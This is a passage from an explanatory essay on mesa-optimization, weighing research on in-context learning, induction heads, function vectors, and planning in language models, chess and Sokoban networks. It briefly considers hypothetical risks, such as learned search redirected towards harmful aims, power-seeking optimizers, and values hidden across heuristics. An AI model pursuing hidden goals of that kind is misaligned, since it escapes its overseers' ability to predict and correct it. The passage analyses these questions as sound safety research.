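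It is unclear what gradient descent would even mean for many language prompts. If a prompt lists France with Paris and Spain with Madrid and then gives Germany, there is no obvious set of coefficients to fit, and the model must already know the answer. Von Oswald and colleagues made a start on this problem by letting a network transform its inputs before the attention layer. The layer then fits a linear rule to the transformed inputs, m(x), instead of the raw ones:

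L(W) = ½ Σᵢ ‖W m(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

The network could learn sine waves this way, even though no straight line fits them. A language model has rich internal representations of words, so a gradient step on top of them could in principle sort reviews into "foo" and "bar". This is the most plausible form of the hypothesis for language, but comparing whole-model fine-tuning with in-context learning hardly tests it.

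*From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu et al., 2024) found that language models do regression well from examples. It still describes the extent to which pretrained transformers use gradient descent as "a topic of debate", even though gradient descent should be easiest to find with numerical prompts. Good predictions show that a model has learned something about the numbers, but not that it used gradient descent, because many methods can produce them.

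### Induction heads

Researchers at Anthropic looked for mechanisms inside language models and then investigated what each one does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism made from two attention heads. An attention head is a unit within a layer that runs its own attention step.

When a model processes the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer copies information from each token into the next one, so the activations at "sat" record that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to "sat" because the activations there record a preceding "cat". It then copies "sat", which raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The induction head needs the information copied by the earlier head, so models with a single layer don't have induction heads.

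Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by feeding models a random series of tokens twice, so that no knowledge of language could help. They classed a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made that token more likely as the next output. An induction head can therefore continue a pattern that never appeared in training, although copying is a very simple kind of learning.

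Brown and colleagues measured in-context learning by few-shot accuracy. The researchers instead used the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which shows how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more. In the models they followed through training, most of this improvement appeared suddenly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump at that point in models of every size with more than one layer.

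The shared timing doesn't prove that induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, and *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) still describes the timing as an "interesting coincidence". But Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier or later, and the jump moved with them. When they disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models, where they described the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning as a hypothesis.

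To do more than repeat text, the heads would have to match tokens that are similar but not identical. When translating an English sentence into French, for example, such a head could find the English word that corresponds to the current French one and output a French word similar in meaning to the English word that came next. Olsson and colleagues found heads that behaved this way, including on translation, and the same heads also copied text literally. The researchers could not trace the full mechanism in large models.

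They mention mesa-optimization only briefly, writing that in-context learning would be an obvious way for hidden optimization to occur in future, "whether or not it does so today". They are concerned because a model's behaviour is harder to predict after a long prompt. They also prefer the term "in-context learning" to "metalearning", because "metalearning" suggests that a model acquires a new ability, when it may only be finding one it already has.

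### A copying head as one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that an induction head could be a special case of gradient descent in context. One can represent each token by a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, and treat each neighbouring pair in the text as an example, with the first token as the input x and the second as the output y. One gradient step from zero weights then gives the prediction η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query), as in the regression networks.

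The product xᵢ·x_query is now 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. If "cat" has been followed by "sat" twice and by "ran" once, the step gives a score of 2η to "sat", η to "ran" and 0 to every other word. An induction head with softmax would give "sat" two-thirds and "ran" one-third. In both cases, the layer looks up earlier occurrences of "cat" and favours the words that followed it.

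The two steps of an induction circuit also match those of the gradient construction. The construction needs an input and its output in the same token, and the first head of an induction circuit combines neighbouring tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network with inputs and outputs in separate tokens. Its first layer began to draw on neighbouring tokens shortly before performance jumped. The trained network did as well as one step of gradient descent rather than two, apparently because it used one layer for copying and the other for learning. They kept softmax in the first layer because the network did not train successfully without it.

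The comparison is correct, but it makes the gradient-descent account less interesting, because if counting which word followed "cat" is gradient descent, then language models certainly do it, and the label explains little about optimization. A second step that uses the errors of the first would distinguish optimization from a lookup. Suppose a prompt contains an example that the model could already predict from the earlier ones. A lookup gives that example as much influence as any other, while a procedure that works on errors should give it less. Von Oswald's deeper regression networks behaved like the error-based procedure, and a similar test on a language model would be more informative than another similarity score.

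### Vectors that carry a task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2023) and *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel et al., 2023) found a different kind of mechanism in pretrained models. As Deutch and colleagues summarize the proposal, the model compresses the examples into a vector, a list of numbers, which then steers it to perform the task. Experimenters can copy this vector from a run with examples into a run without any. If the examples were pairs of opposites, the model will then often answer a new word with its opposite, although nothing in the prompt indicates the task.

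This looks very much like task location, with the vector specifying which known task to perform, but learning could produce it too. The coefficients that a regression network works out from its prompt are also a list of numbers, and inserting them into another run would make that network apply the new rule. Distinguishing location from learning requires testing whether a vector can encode a rule the model did not already have, and opposites are a poor test of that.

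Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 language models. They disabled each kind and found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training, which could explain why induction heads appear just as in-context learning improves but aren't responsible for most few-shot learning later. These results don't necessarily contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured the loss on ordinary text, where copying helps predict repeated names and phrases.

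Work on small networks also suggests that in-context learning involves more than copying. *Beyond Induction Heads* extends the usual copying task so that a network must infer from examples which task to perform. This ability emerged in several phases, each with its own circuit, whereas induction heads form in a single phase.

### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, returned to the idea that a prompt acts like an update to the weights, and removed the need to drop the softmax. They consider a transformer block, which consists of an attention layer followed by a small network. Let a(x) be the attention output for a token x on its own, a(C, x) the output when the context C comes before it, and W the first grid of weights in the small network. Removing the context and changing the weights by the following amount leaves the block's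 output exactly the same:

ΔW = W [a(C, x) − a(x)] a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

The change has rank 1, meaning that multiplying one column of numbers by one row produces the entire grid. It is the smallest change that would work in this way.

The formula always works because, whenever a layer multiplies an input by a weight, one can describe a change in the input as a change in the weight. For example, if the weight is 3 and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 5, the result rises from 6 to 15. A weight of 7.5 would give the same 15 from the original output of 2, and the formula gives the difference between the two weights, 4.5.

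Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because the model never computes it. The ordinary forward pass gives the same result that applying the update would. The update also depends on the token x. If the context raises another token's attention output from 2 to 4, the weight for that token must be 6, not 7.5. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes one change that applies to every later input. The researchers could approximate the separate updates with a single fixed one, fitted to as many as 100 queries, but they tested this on a one-layer network trained for regression.

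They also show that, as a prompt grows token by token, the series of implicit updates has the form of gradient descent. But each step has its own loss, defined from the update it is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that any series of changes can be written this way. If a weight goes from 3 to 7.5 and then to 1, we can choose a loss for each step that the change reduces, even if the model's predictions get worse. The identity holds for prompts that contain no task and for networks with random weights, so by itself it can't show that training produced an optimizer.

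It does show how a network with fixed weights can behave as if someone had edited them, and how small that edit can be. Other researchers had already used rank-1 changes to alter individual facts stored in language models. In blocks with the usual skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the full formula also adds a vector much like the function vectors that carry a task. A prompt, a function vector and a small edit to the weights can therefore have closely related effects.

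Dherin and colleagues looked for evidence of learning in transformers trained on linear regression. The implicit updates reduced the error on new cases much as fine-tuning did, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. This result doesn't follow from the algebra, because the formula would hold even if the updates made the predictions worse. But these networks were trained on the same sort of problem as von Oswald's, where their only task was to learn from examples.

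## Does predicting text lead a model to search ahead?

The counting rule for coins learns without searching, so GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt is not enough to show that it searches. In September 2020 John Maxwell, who wrote on the same alignment forum as Demski and Shah, offered an argument that did not depend on in-context learning. His post, "Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize and how we might change this", grew out of the discussion of orthonormal's *Developmental Stages of GPTs*. It argued that predicting the next word rewards lookahead, which means computing possible later words to choose the present one.

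### Beam search and a poem about cheese

A program that generates text with a language model can take the most likely word at every step. This greedy rule sometimes picks a word that makes the text hard to continue. Maxwell imagined an unfinished poem about cheeses in which the most likely next word is "orange". That is a reasonable colour for a cheese, but hardly anything rhymes with it, so the next line would be hard to write.

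Beam search is a common way around the problem. The program keeps a small number of unfinished continuations. At each step it extends all of them with possible next words, scores each result by multiplying the probabilities of its words, and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is called the beam width. With a width of 1, beam search is the same as the greedy rule.

Suppose the model gives "orange" a probability of 0.5 and "gold" 0.3, and the likeliest rhyming line has a probability of 0.01 after "orange" and 0.05 after "gold". The full continuation then scores 0.005 with "orange" and 0.015 with "gold". A greedy program picks "orange" without comparing the full continuations, while a program with a wider beam can keep both words until it has scored the rhyming lines. Beam search compares candidates by an explicit score, so it counts as search in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

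Beam search normally runs outside the model, but Maxwell thought training might build something like it inside. He compared an ordinary "naive" GPT with one "amplified" by beam search. The amplified version runs beam search using the naive model, then averages the distribution of first words in the continuations it finds with the naive prediction. Poets have to find rhymes, so "marigold" is more likely to appear in the training poem than the naive model predicts. If the naive model gives "marigold" a probability of 0.02, and the word opens 30 percent of the continuations that beam search finds, an equal average gives it 0.16, which reduces the loss on that word from 3.9 to 1.8. Maxwell concluded that gradient descent would favour structures that look ahead.

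He also had a reason to think a transformer could do it. Gradient descent and most other search methods need many sequential steps, and GPT-3 has only 96 layers. Beam search needs few sequential steps because it processes several candidates in parallel, though the number of layers would still limit how far ahead it could search.

Maxwell cared about this because a model that had learned to look ahead for rhymes might use the same ability elsewhere. For example, if the training text contained chess problems that require a win in six turns against the best defence, a model with general lookahead could search for such a game, even though nobody had asked it to become a planner. He worried that such a model might also make plans or search for ideas that happened to be harmful.

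He suggested two remedies. One was to train models the way BERT is trained, to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, which should leave less to gain from lookahead. The other was to run the beam-search version alongside training and skip any update that moved the model towards the beam-search version's predictions. A commenter with some experience of training language models expected that, under the second remedy, a model would learn forms of lookahead that the check didn't measure.

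Maxwell acknowledges a simpler possibility in the post, but I think it deserves more weight. A model could learn which words are hard to rhyme and give them lower probability at the ends of lines in poems. It would then avoid "orange" without considering any possible next lines.

### What a perfect predictor would gain

Nostalgebraist, who had argued in May that GPT-3 mostly locates tasks, doubted that internal beam search would help much, because even the best possible forecast of a text, like a weather forecast, soon goes wrong. People write to tell readers something they could not have worked out from the beginning of the text, and a model has no information about who wrote it or for whom, so its forecast will differ from the real text after a few words. Nostalgebraist pointed out that "orange" might even be the right prediction if the writer was making a point about rhymes. In Maxwell's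 own post, an ellipsis followed the unfinished line.

Maxwell answered that lookahead only has to be better than no lookahead, even if it is inaccurate. That is a fair reply, but the size of the benefit is still an open question, and a small benefit may not justify the weights a search procedure would take up.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who posted as capybaralet, raised a more basic objection. The correct probability of the next word already takes the future into account:

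P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word, continuation | text so far)

The probability of a next word is the sum of the probabilities of every continuation that begins with it. A model that already predicts the next word correctly gains nothing by computing this sum. Beam search could even make its predictions worse, because it looks for the single most likely continuation, while the training loss rewards accurate probabilities over all of them. If poets write "orange" half the time and "gold" three times in ten, the correct predictions are 0.5 and 0.3, even if the most likely couplet begins with "gold".

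Maxwell agreed that nothing can improve a perfect predictor, but his argument was about the imperfect ones that training produces. Krueger had already allowed that a network estimating these odds in a single forward pass might sometimes approximate beam search. Nostalgebraist was not persuaded, arguing that a model would benefit from lookahead only if it contained a good predictor that ignored the future, with a search procedure built on top, and that there seemed to be no reason for training to produce that division.

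Maxwell is right that we can learn little about how an imperfect predictor works by considering a perfect one. But given that, his argument shows only that training rewards sensitivity to what comes later, not that search is the most efficient way to achieve it. He and nostalgebraist also agreed that a short lookahead probably doesn't extend easily into a long one in a transformer, unlike in a recurrent network. This makes it look harder for a model to progress from looking ahead for rhymes to searching ahead in chess.

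Training also rewards preparing for later words, independently of beam search. Attention reads activations from earlier positions, so the gradient from an error on the last word of a line also updates the weights that produced those activations. Computation at the start of a line can therefore lower the loss at its end, even if it doesn't help predict the next word.

Maxwell also noticed that OpenAI didn't seem to offer beam search for GPT-3, and wondered whether this was because the model already did it internally. Others in the thread had a more mundane explanation, that beam search makes models of this kind produce repetitive text.

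### "A" or "an"

One commenter thought that text prediction calls for foresight "very frequently, perhaps universally". To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs some idea of the next word. Most sentences and paragraphs similarly require some idea of how they will continue. But the commenter didn't think GPT-3 used beam search to look ahead. They thought it more likely used concepts that span many words, such as being in the middle of a particular idiom.

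Maxwell called this a learned heuristic and found it much less worrying, because such a rule is hard to use for planning in another field. The commenter then asked what he would call a model that considers several ways the text might continue and judges which is most likely. Maxwell replied that mesa-optimization probably isn't binary, and that the important question is whether the ability transfers to other domains.

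The probability of "an" is the total probability of all the possible next words that begin with a vowel sound. If a model expects "tiger" with a probability of 0.7 and "orangutan" with 0.3, it should give "a" 0.7 and "an" 0.3. To do this, it needs to add up probabilities rather than choose a word. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* reports a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting "an" and whose weights line up with the model's representation of that word. The paper does not fully explain how the model determines that a vowel sound is coming, so the finding shows where the prediction comes out but not how far ahead the network looked.

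### The rabbit at the end of the line

Anthropic's researchers tested nearly the same case as Maxwell's. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised up to the last word and then chose a rhyme that made sense.

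The researchers used a replacement model, a copy in which 30 million "features" replace part of each layer. Each feature responds to something a person can recognize, such as a word or a rhyme. They traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit", then changed those features in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

Important parts of the circuit were at the newline, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model moved towards "habit", and the words leading up to the ending changed as well. The "rabbit" features had also contributed to the word "like", which prepares for a comparison. Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when done at the newline. The researchers injected "rabbit"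 or "green" at the planning stage in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the new line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. One poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

This is strong evidence that a language model can choose a later word in advance and write towards it. It is less clear how often that happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool missed some features. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are its successes. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further as an assistant, so the result can't show that text prediction alone produced the planning.

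### Most open models rhyme without the handoff

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) set two requirements for distinguishing planning from improvising. A representation of the future word must be active at an earlier position, and it must influence the words leading up to that future word. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) similarly looked for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line and for words in the second line that help to reach it. They reported evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

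Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen-3 models plan more successfully as they get larger, but plan little when completing couplets. The larger models still rhymed more than half the time, so a good rhyme doesn't prove that the model chose it in advance.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information in a model's activations from the information the model uses. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the newline. In all three model families they tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the rhyming word was easier to predict in larger models. But on ordinary text, probes predicting eight words ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies.

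They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and copied in activations from the same line ending in "fear". If the model's second line then rhymed with "fear", the copied activations had influenced the rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position, over five pairs of lines with 20 attempts each.

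| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word, % switched | Replaced at the newline, % switched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |

Only the largest Gemma used the information at the newline. Around its 30th layer, influence shifted from the rhyme word to the newline, and Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads. All the other models still relied on the rhyme word in the first line as they generated text, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the newline.

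Even Gemma's handoff may not be a plan in the sense of the rabbit study. The five heads carry information forward from the rhyme word, which could be the sound to match rather than a chosen ending. The patching test can't distinguish these possibilities, because any word that rhymes with "fear" counts. Injecting "rabbit" into Claude 3.5 Haiku was a more specific test, because it produced one particular word.

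Rhyme may also be a special case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that small transformers have dedicated features for groups of rhymes, and attributes this to the amount of poetry and nursery rhymes on the web. A search for similar features for types of code or for cooking found none. The models may still plan in those areas in ways this method can't detect.

These open models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The missing handoff in a model with 70 billion weights is therefore poor evidence about the strongest current models, especially since the rhyme information at the newline grew with model size in every family.

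### Chess without a search program

Looking ahead clearly helps in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a hand-written program that searches through possible games, but the researchers tested the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that reads one position and gives a probability for each legal move. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could look for information about a move at the square where the piece would land.

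"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests a network on about 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000 because the network solved them and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook lands should affect its choice of the knight move.

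Patching showed that it did. The researchers copied in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the landing square of the player's second move (the rook's, in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential remaining square had an average effect of only 0.55.

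Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Deleting the single attention value that controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a simple probe identified the player's following move with 92 percent accuracy.

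These results come from puzzles chosen to need lookahead, and they were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. Still, the evidence for some lookahead is very good. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network's learned preferences can override its lookahead when it chooses a move.

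### Plans that change in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network trained by reward to play the game on an 8-by-8 grid. The network had no built-in model of the game or planning program. Krueger, who had objected to Maxwell in 2020, co-wrote the paper.

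Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard for planning than the rhyme studies did. A network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

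The plans also changed as the network ran. In one example, it began planning a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it extended several paths at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which the researchers compared to a known method called bidirectional search. They could steer the network's moves by altering the plans in its activations. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time before a move, as one would expect if it used that time to improve the plans.

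The comparison with bidirectional search is based on inspecting examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist and affect play. Of the studies here, this one still comes closest to showing search inside a network. The network had two advantages over GPT-3. Training rewarded it for the results of its actions, and it could run several rounds of computation on the same board before it moved.

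### Holding a word in mind and choosing by score

The 2019 definition requires choosing among candidates by score, so representing a later word is not enough to meet it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", but it could have settled on one without scoring the lines they would lead to. The sound of "grab it" would activate both words, the carrot in the first line would further activate "rabbit", and the more active word would win. This is search only in the broad sense that had made Scholl a "search panpsychist".

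To show more, researchers would have to find something in the activations that tracks how well a line ending in each word would turn out, then change that estimate while leaving both candidate words in place. If the model's choice changed with the estimate, the case for search would be much stronger. Lindsey and colleagues instead changed the candidates, and Jenner and colleagues disturbed the moves. In Sokoban, rejecting a blocked route is a kind of evaluation, though a route that can't work is easier to reject than one that works slightly less well.

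There is a little direct evidence on whether language models can compare options without writing out their reasoning. In an informal one-day experiment, models had to pick the best candidate from a list this way. Only GPT-4 Turbo could do so to some extent, and only if the instructions came before the list. A model that gets the criterion first can score each candidate as it reads, then find the highest score. This is a modest kind of search, since the model is given the options. The experiment is too old and informal to establish what current models cannot do.

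This evidence doesn't support the inference, which some readers drew in 2020, that a model that learns from its prompt contains an optimizer that searches. Models can look ahead without any worked examples in their input. The carrot prompt contained only a heading and one line of verse, and the chess network reads a single position. An induction head, by contrast, learns from the prompt without representing any word beyond the next one.

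A rise in few-shot accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model looks ahead, nor is a planned rhyme evidence of an inner learner. Maxwell's argument holds up better than the inference from in-context learning, because he picked out a kind of text where foresight helps and a later language model turned out to use foresight there. He feared a more general search that a model could redirect from rhymes to chess or to a harmful aim, but choosing "rabbit" in advance doesn't require a retargetable search.

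## Does an inner learner have an objective or goals of its own?

People often disagreed about whether an inner learner in GPT-3 had goals of its own because they meant different things by optimization. In an earlier essay, Demski had distinguished selection from control. Selection is comparing options by a score and keeping the best, as beam search does with unfinished lines of verse. Control is steering a situation as it unfolds, without being able to undo an action and try another. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by switching the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without comparing possible outcomes.

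In an August 2020 post on GPT-3 and the bandit players, Demski used this distinction to describe three kinds of system that training might produce. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search, such as a planning algorithm, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller steers effectively towards an objective by any means, including thermostat-like rules and memorized responses. A mesa-learner has acquired a learning procedure that runs while its weights are fixed. These kinds overlap, since a bandit player is both a mesa-learner and a mesa-controller, and every mesa-searcher is also a mesa-controller. The 2019 definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers only mesa-searchers.

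Controllers seem safer than searchers because they follow simple rules and don't model the world or plan around obstacles. Demski thought mesa-learners weakened this argument. They may not search either, but a reinforcement-learning procedure inside a network can adapt to new situations and produce clever behaviour that its training never contained. This concern applies more to a bandit player than to a text predictor, because a system can learn without steering anything, as the urn that tracks coin tosses does.

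### Where search begins

In 2021, Demski went further and argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer would not require explicit search, partly because there is no clear line between search and other kinds of computation. The spectrum starts with trying every option. Searches guided by rules of thumb come next, followed by methods such as binary search and Newton's method, which exploit the structure of a problem but still work in repeated steps. Calculus gives the answer directly, decision trees compute even less, and a lookup table only stores answers.

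Four different programs can return the x that makes x(10 − x) as large as possible. The first tries every whole number from 0 to 10 and keeps the best one. The second starts with any number and keeps adjusting it in the direction that increases the result. The third uses a rule from calculus and returns half the number in the bracket. The fourth looks up the answer in a table. All four return 5. If the 10 becomes 14, the lookup table fails unless it has an entry for 14, but the calculus rule gives 7 without searching.

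Fu and colleagues compared the layers of a regression transformer with Newton's method, so whether that transformer is a mesa-optimizer depends on where one draws the line between search and control. Demski proposed counting both searchers and controllers because, he argued, they are equally worrying if they are equally effective at bringing about a bad outcome. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they will be easier to guard against, but that is no reason to leave them out.

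Demski objected to this himself, asking why a network would memorize effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. He answered that realistic networks compress their strategies instead of storing them one by one, and compressed strategies can generalize wrongly to new situations.

A discussion under his 2020 post gives some reason to expect compact networks to search anyway. A circuit that simulates a search needs to be only somewhat larger than the number of steps the search takes, whereas a table of memorized answers needs an entry for every possible input. They are about the same size only when the search takes exponentially long. However, the argument applies to the smallest possible circuits, and nobody knows how close gradient descent gets to them.

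Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy, and that "competent policy" would be a plainer name. Demski accepted the point and wanted to add the requirement that the system not be totally myopic. A system that answers each question without regard to what happens afterwards isn't steering the world anywhere, even if its answers are bad. Demski was not sure how to define myopia. He had once used "agent" for something that is both a searcher and a controller, using an internal search to steer something outside itself, and Ngo liked that definition.

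I think Demski's category is too broad for the question about GPT-3. He may be right that safety researchers should guard against every competent system that steers towards a bad outcome, but we can't use a term that covers all of them to determine whether learning from a prompt adds an objective.

The same post considers a more useful test, which is whether a system represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to plan. A network without such a representation might overgeneralize and pick up a bad habit, but there is little reason to expect its next one to serve the same end. A commenter disagreed, arguing that training could spread a single value across many interlocking heuristics, much as people who want to hide what they value can still act on it effectively. That is possible, but something would have to keep the heuristics aligned on unfamiliar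 inputs, and an explicit objective is the most obvious candidate.

### The December 2022 exchange

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in their abstract that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers" because they fit a model by gradient descent during the forward pass. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, summarized the work in a forum post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. A reader called davidad commented that the headline was "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

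One commenter accepted that the network was running an optimization process but denied that this mattered much. The usual worries about optimizers, such as that they will seek power because power helps with almost any aim, depend on what they optimize. A regression loss ranks possible lines only by how well they fit some points, not by what happens in the world. The commenter thought it equally unimportant whether a network contains something that minimizes (x² − 2)².

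Another commenter answered that the 2019 definition doesn't mention consequences. If only power-seeking systems counted as optimizers, gradient descent, the standard example of a base optimizer, wouldn't be one. The two commenters hardly disagreed about the network, since both thought it optimized something and neither thought it sought power.

Participants in the thread then qualified the headline claim. Some people had doubted that training would ever build an internal optimization algorithm, because such an algorithm seemed too inefficient or complicated to be worth it. The regression networks are good evidence against that doubt, but no evidence against the separate doubt that training would favour optimizers concerned with consequences over ones that only fit data. One participant predicted that researchers would eventually find the first, more worrying kind in Decision Transformers,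 which predict actions from a record of play and a target score.

Nostalgebraist disputed the premise that the others had shared, and argued that these networks lack the explicit objective that the 2019 definition requires. A program that takes any function and returns its derivative is very different from one that computes a fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of the squared error, and the transformers are like the second program. Nostalgebraist thought it was "vacuous" to call them optimizers, because any program counts as one if you choose a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does.

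### What would have to change for another loss

The gradient step on squared error is:

w ← w + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

The bracket holds the error on example i, and it appears there because the slope of a squared error is proportional to the error. To minimize the sum of the absolute errors instead, the step has to use only the sign of each error:

w ← w + η Σᵢ sign(yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

To minimize the largest error, the step has to use only the example with that error. Suppose a prompt contains the input-output pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 8), where only the first two follow the doubling rule. The query is 3, the weight starts at zero and the step size is 0.1.

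| Loss | What the step uses | Prediction after one step | Prediction when the loss is as low as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors | Every error, at full size | 5.4 | 9 |
| Absolute errors | The sign of every error | 1.2 | 6 |
| Largest error | The sign of the worst error | 0.3 | 12 |

Von Oswald's linear attention network contains no number or list of numbers that represents "squared error" and that an experimenter could replace. Making a layer minimize absolute errors instead would require rebuilding it. The layer's values are the remaining errors multiplied by η, but minimizing absolute errors by gradient descent requires the sign of each error. Taking a sign isn't a linear operation, so every layer would need an extra nonlinear step. To minimize the largest error, the network would also have to compare errors across examples.

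A general-purpose program can do this because it takes the loss as an input. It computes the loss at the current weight and at a weight 0.01 higher, then divides the change by 0.01. For the three examples above, this gives slopes of about −18 for squared errors and −4 for absolute errors, which lead to the first two predictions in the table. The program would work equally well for a loss its programmer never thought of.

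The layer can take a step that increases its loss, which is another reason to doubt that it pursues that loss in a strong sense. On the examples (3, 6) and (6, 12), a step of size 0.1 overshoots so far that the squared loss rises from 90 to about 1,100. A search that checked its candidates against the loss would have rejected this step, but the layer takes it because its weights compute that step.

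Still, the layer isn't completely fixed. It always reduces a squared loss, but that loss is computed on the examples in the prompt, so it is different for every prompt.

Chan agreed that "retargetable search process" was a sensible reading of "optimizer", but asked what counts as retargetable. Would a circuit qualify if some prompts made it minimize absolute errors and others the largest error? Would it qualify if no prompt could switch it, but changing one weight would? And how much of the circuit could researchers change before they were building a new one? He suspected that "optimizer", like "agent", has no sharp cutoff.

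I think the first of his cases has a fairly clear answer. A network that held all three formulas and used the prompt to select one would be more flexible than von Oswald's, but it would fail on a fourth loss, while the general program would handle the fourth as well as the others. The test is how well the system does on objectives it wasn't trained on, and the same test separates learning a new task from locating a known one.

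### Objectives that come from the prompt

Nostalgebraist added that if real language models infer the objective from the prompt, a hard-wired step that reduces squared error can't explain how they do it. The clearest case is in-context reinforcement learning, where the context records actions and the rewards that followed, and the model has to infer which actions lead to reward.

The bandit-playing agents in *RL²* and in the work of Wang and colleagues worked this way. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues obtained similar behaviour from prediction alone, using Algorithm Distillation. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents improving at many related tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the agents' next actions from long stretches of the recordings. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer improved by trial and error with its weights fixed. Chan's summary counts both methods as mesa-optimization.

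This case is closer to GPT-3 than the bandit players are, because training never rewarded the transformer for earning anything. It learned to continue records of agents that happened to improve with practice. If the recorded agents had got worse, the same training should have produced a transformer that got worse too. So although "it seeks reward" describes the transformer's behavior on these tasks well, it is a poor explanation of that behavior.

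Language models can also improve from scores in a prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song and colleagues (2025) added each of a model's attempts to its prompt with a numerical reward, then asked it to try again. Over several rounds, the model got better at number puzzles and creative writing. A learner like this is much easier to retarget than the gradient layer, since whoever writes the scores decides what it works towards.

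But being easy to retarget doesn't show that a model has goals of its own, and in one respect it is evidence against them. The red-seeking maze system in *Risks from Learned Optimization* was worrying because it combined a flexible ability to navigate with a fixed target. In-context learning is evidence of flexibility, but a model that readily works towards one thing in one prompt and the opposite in the next shows no sign of a fixed target.

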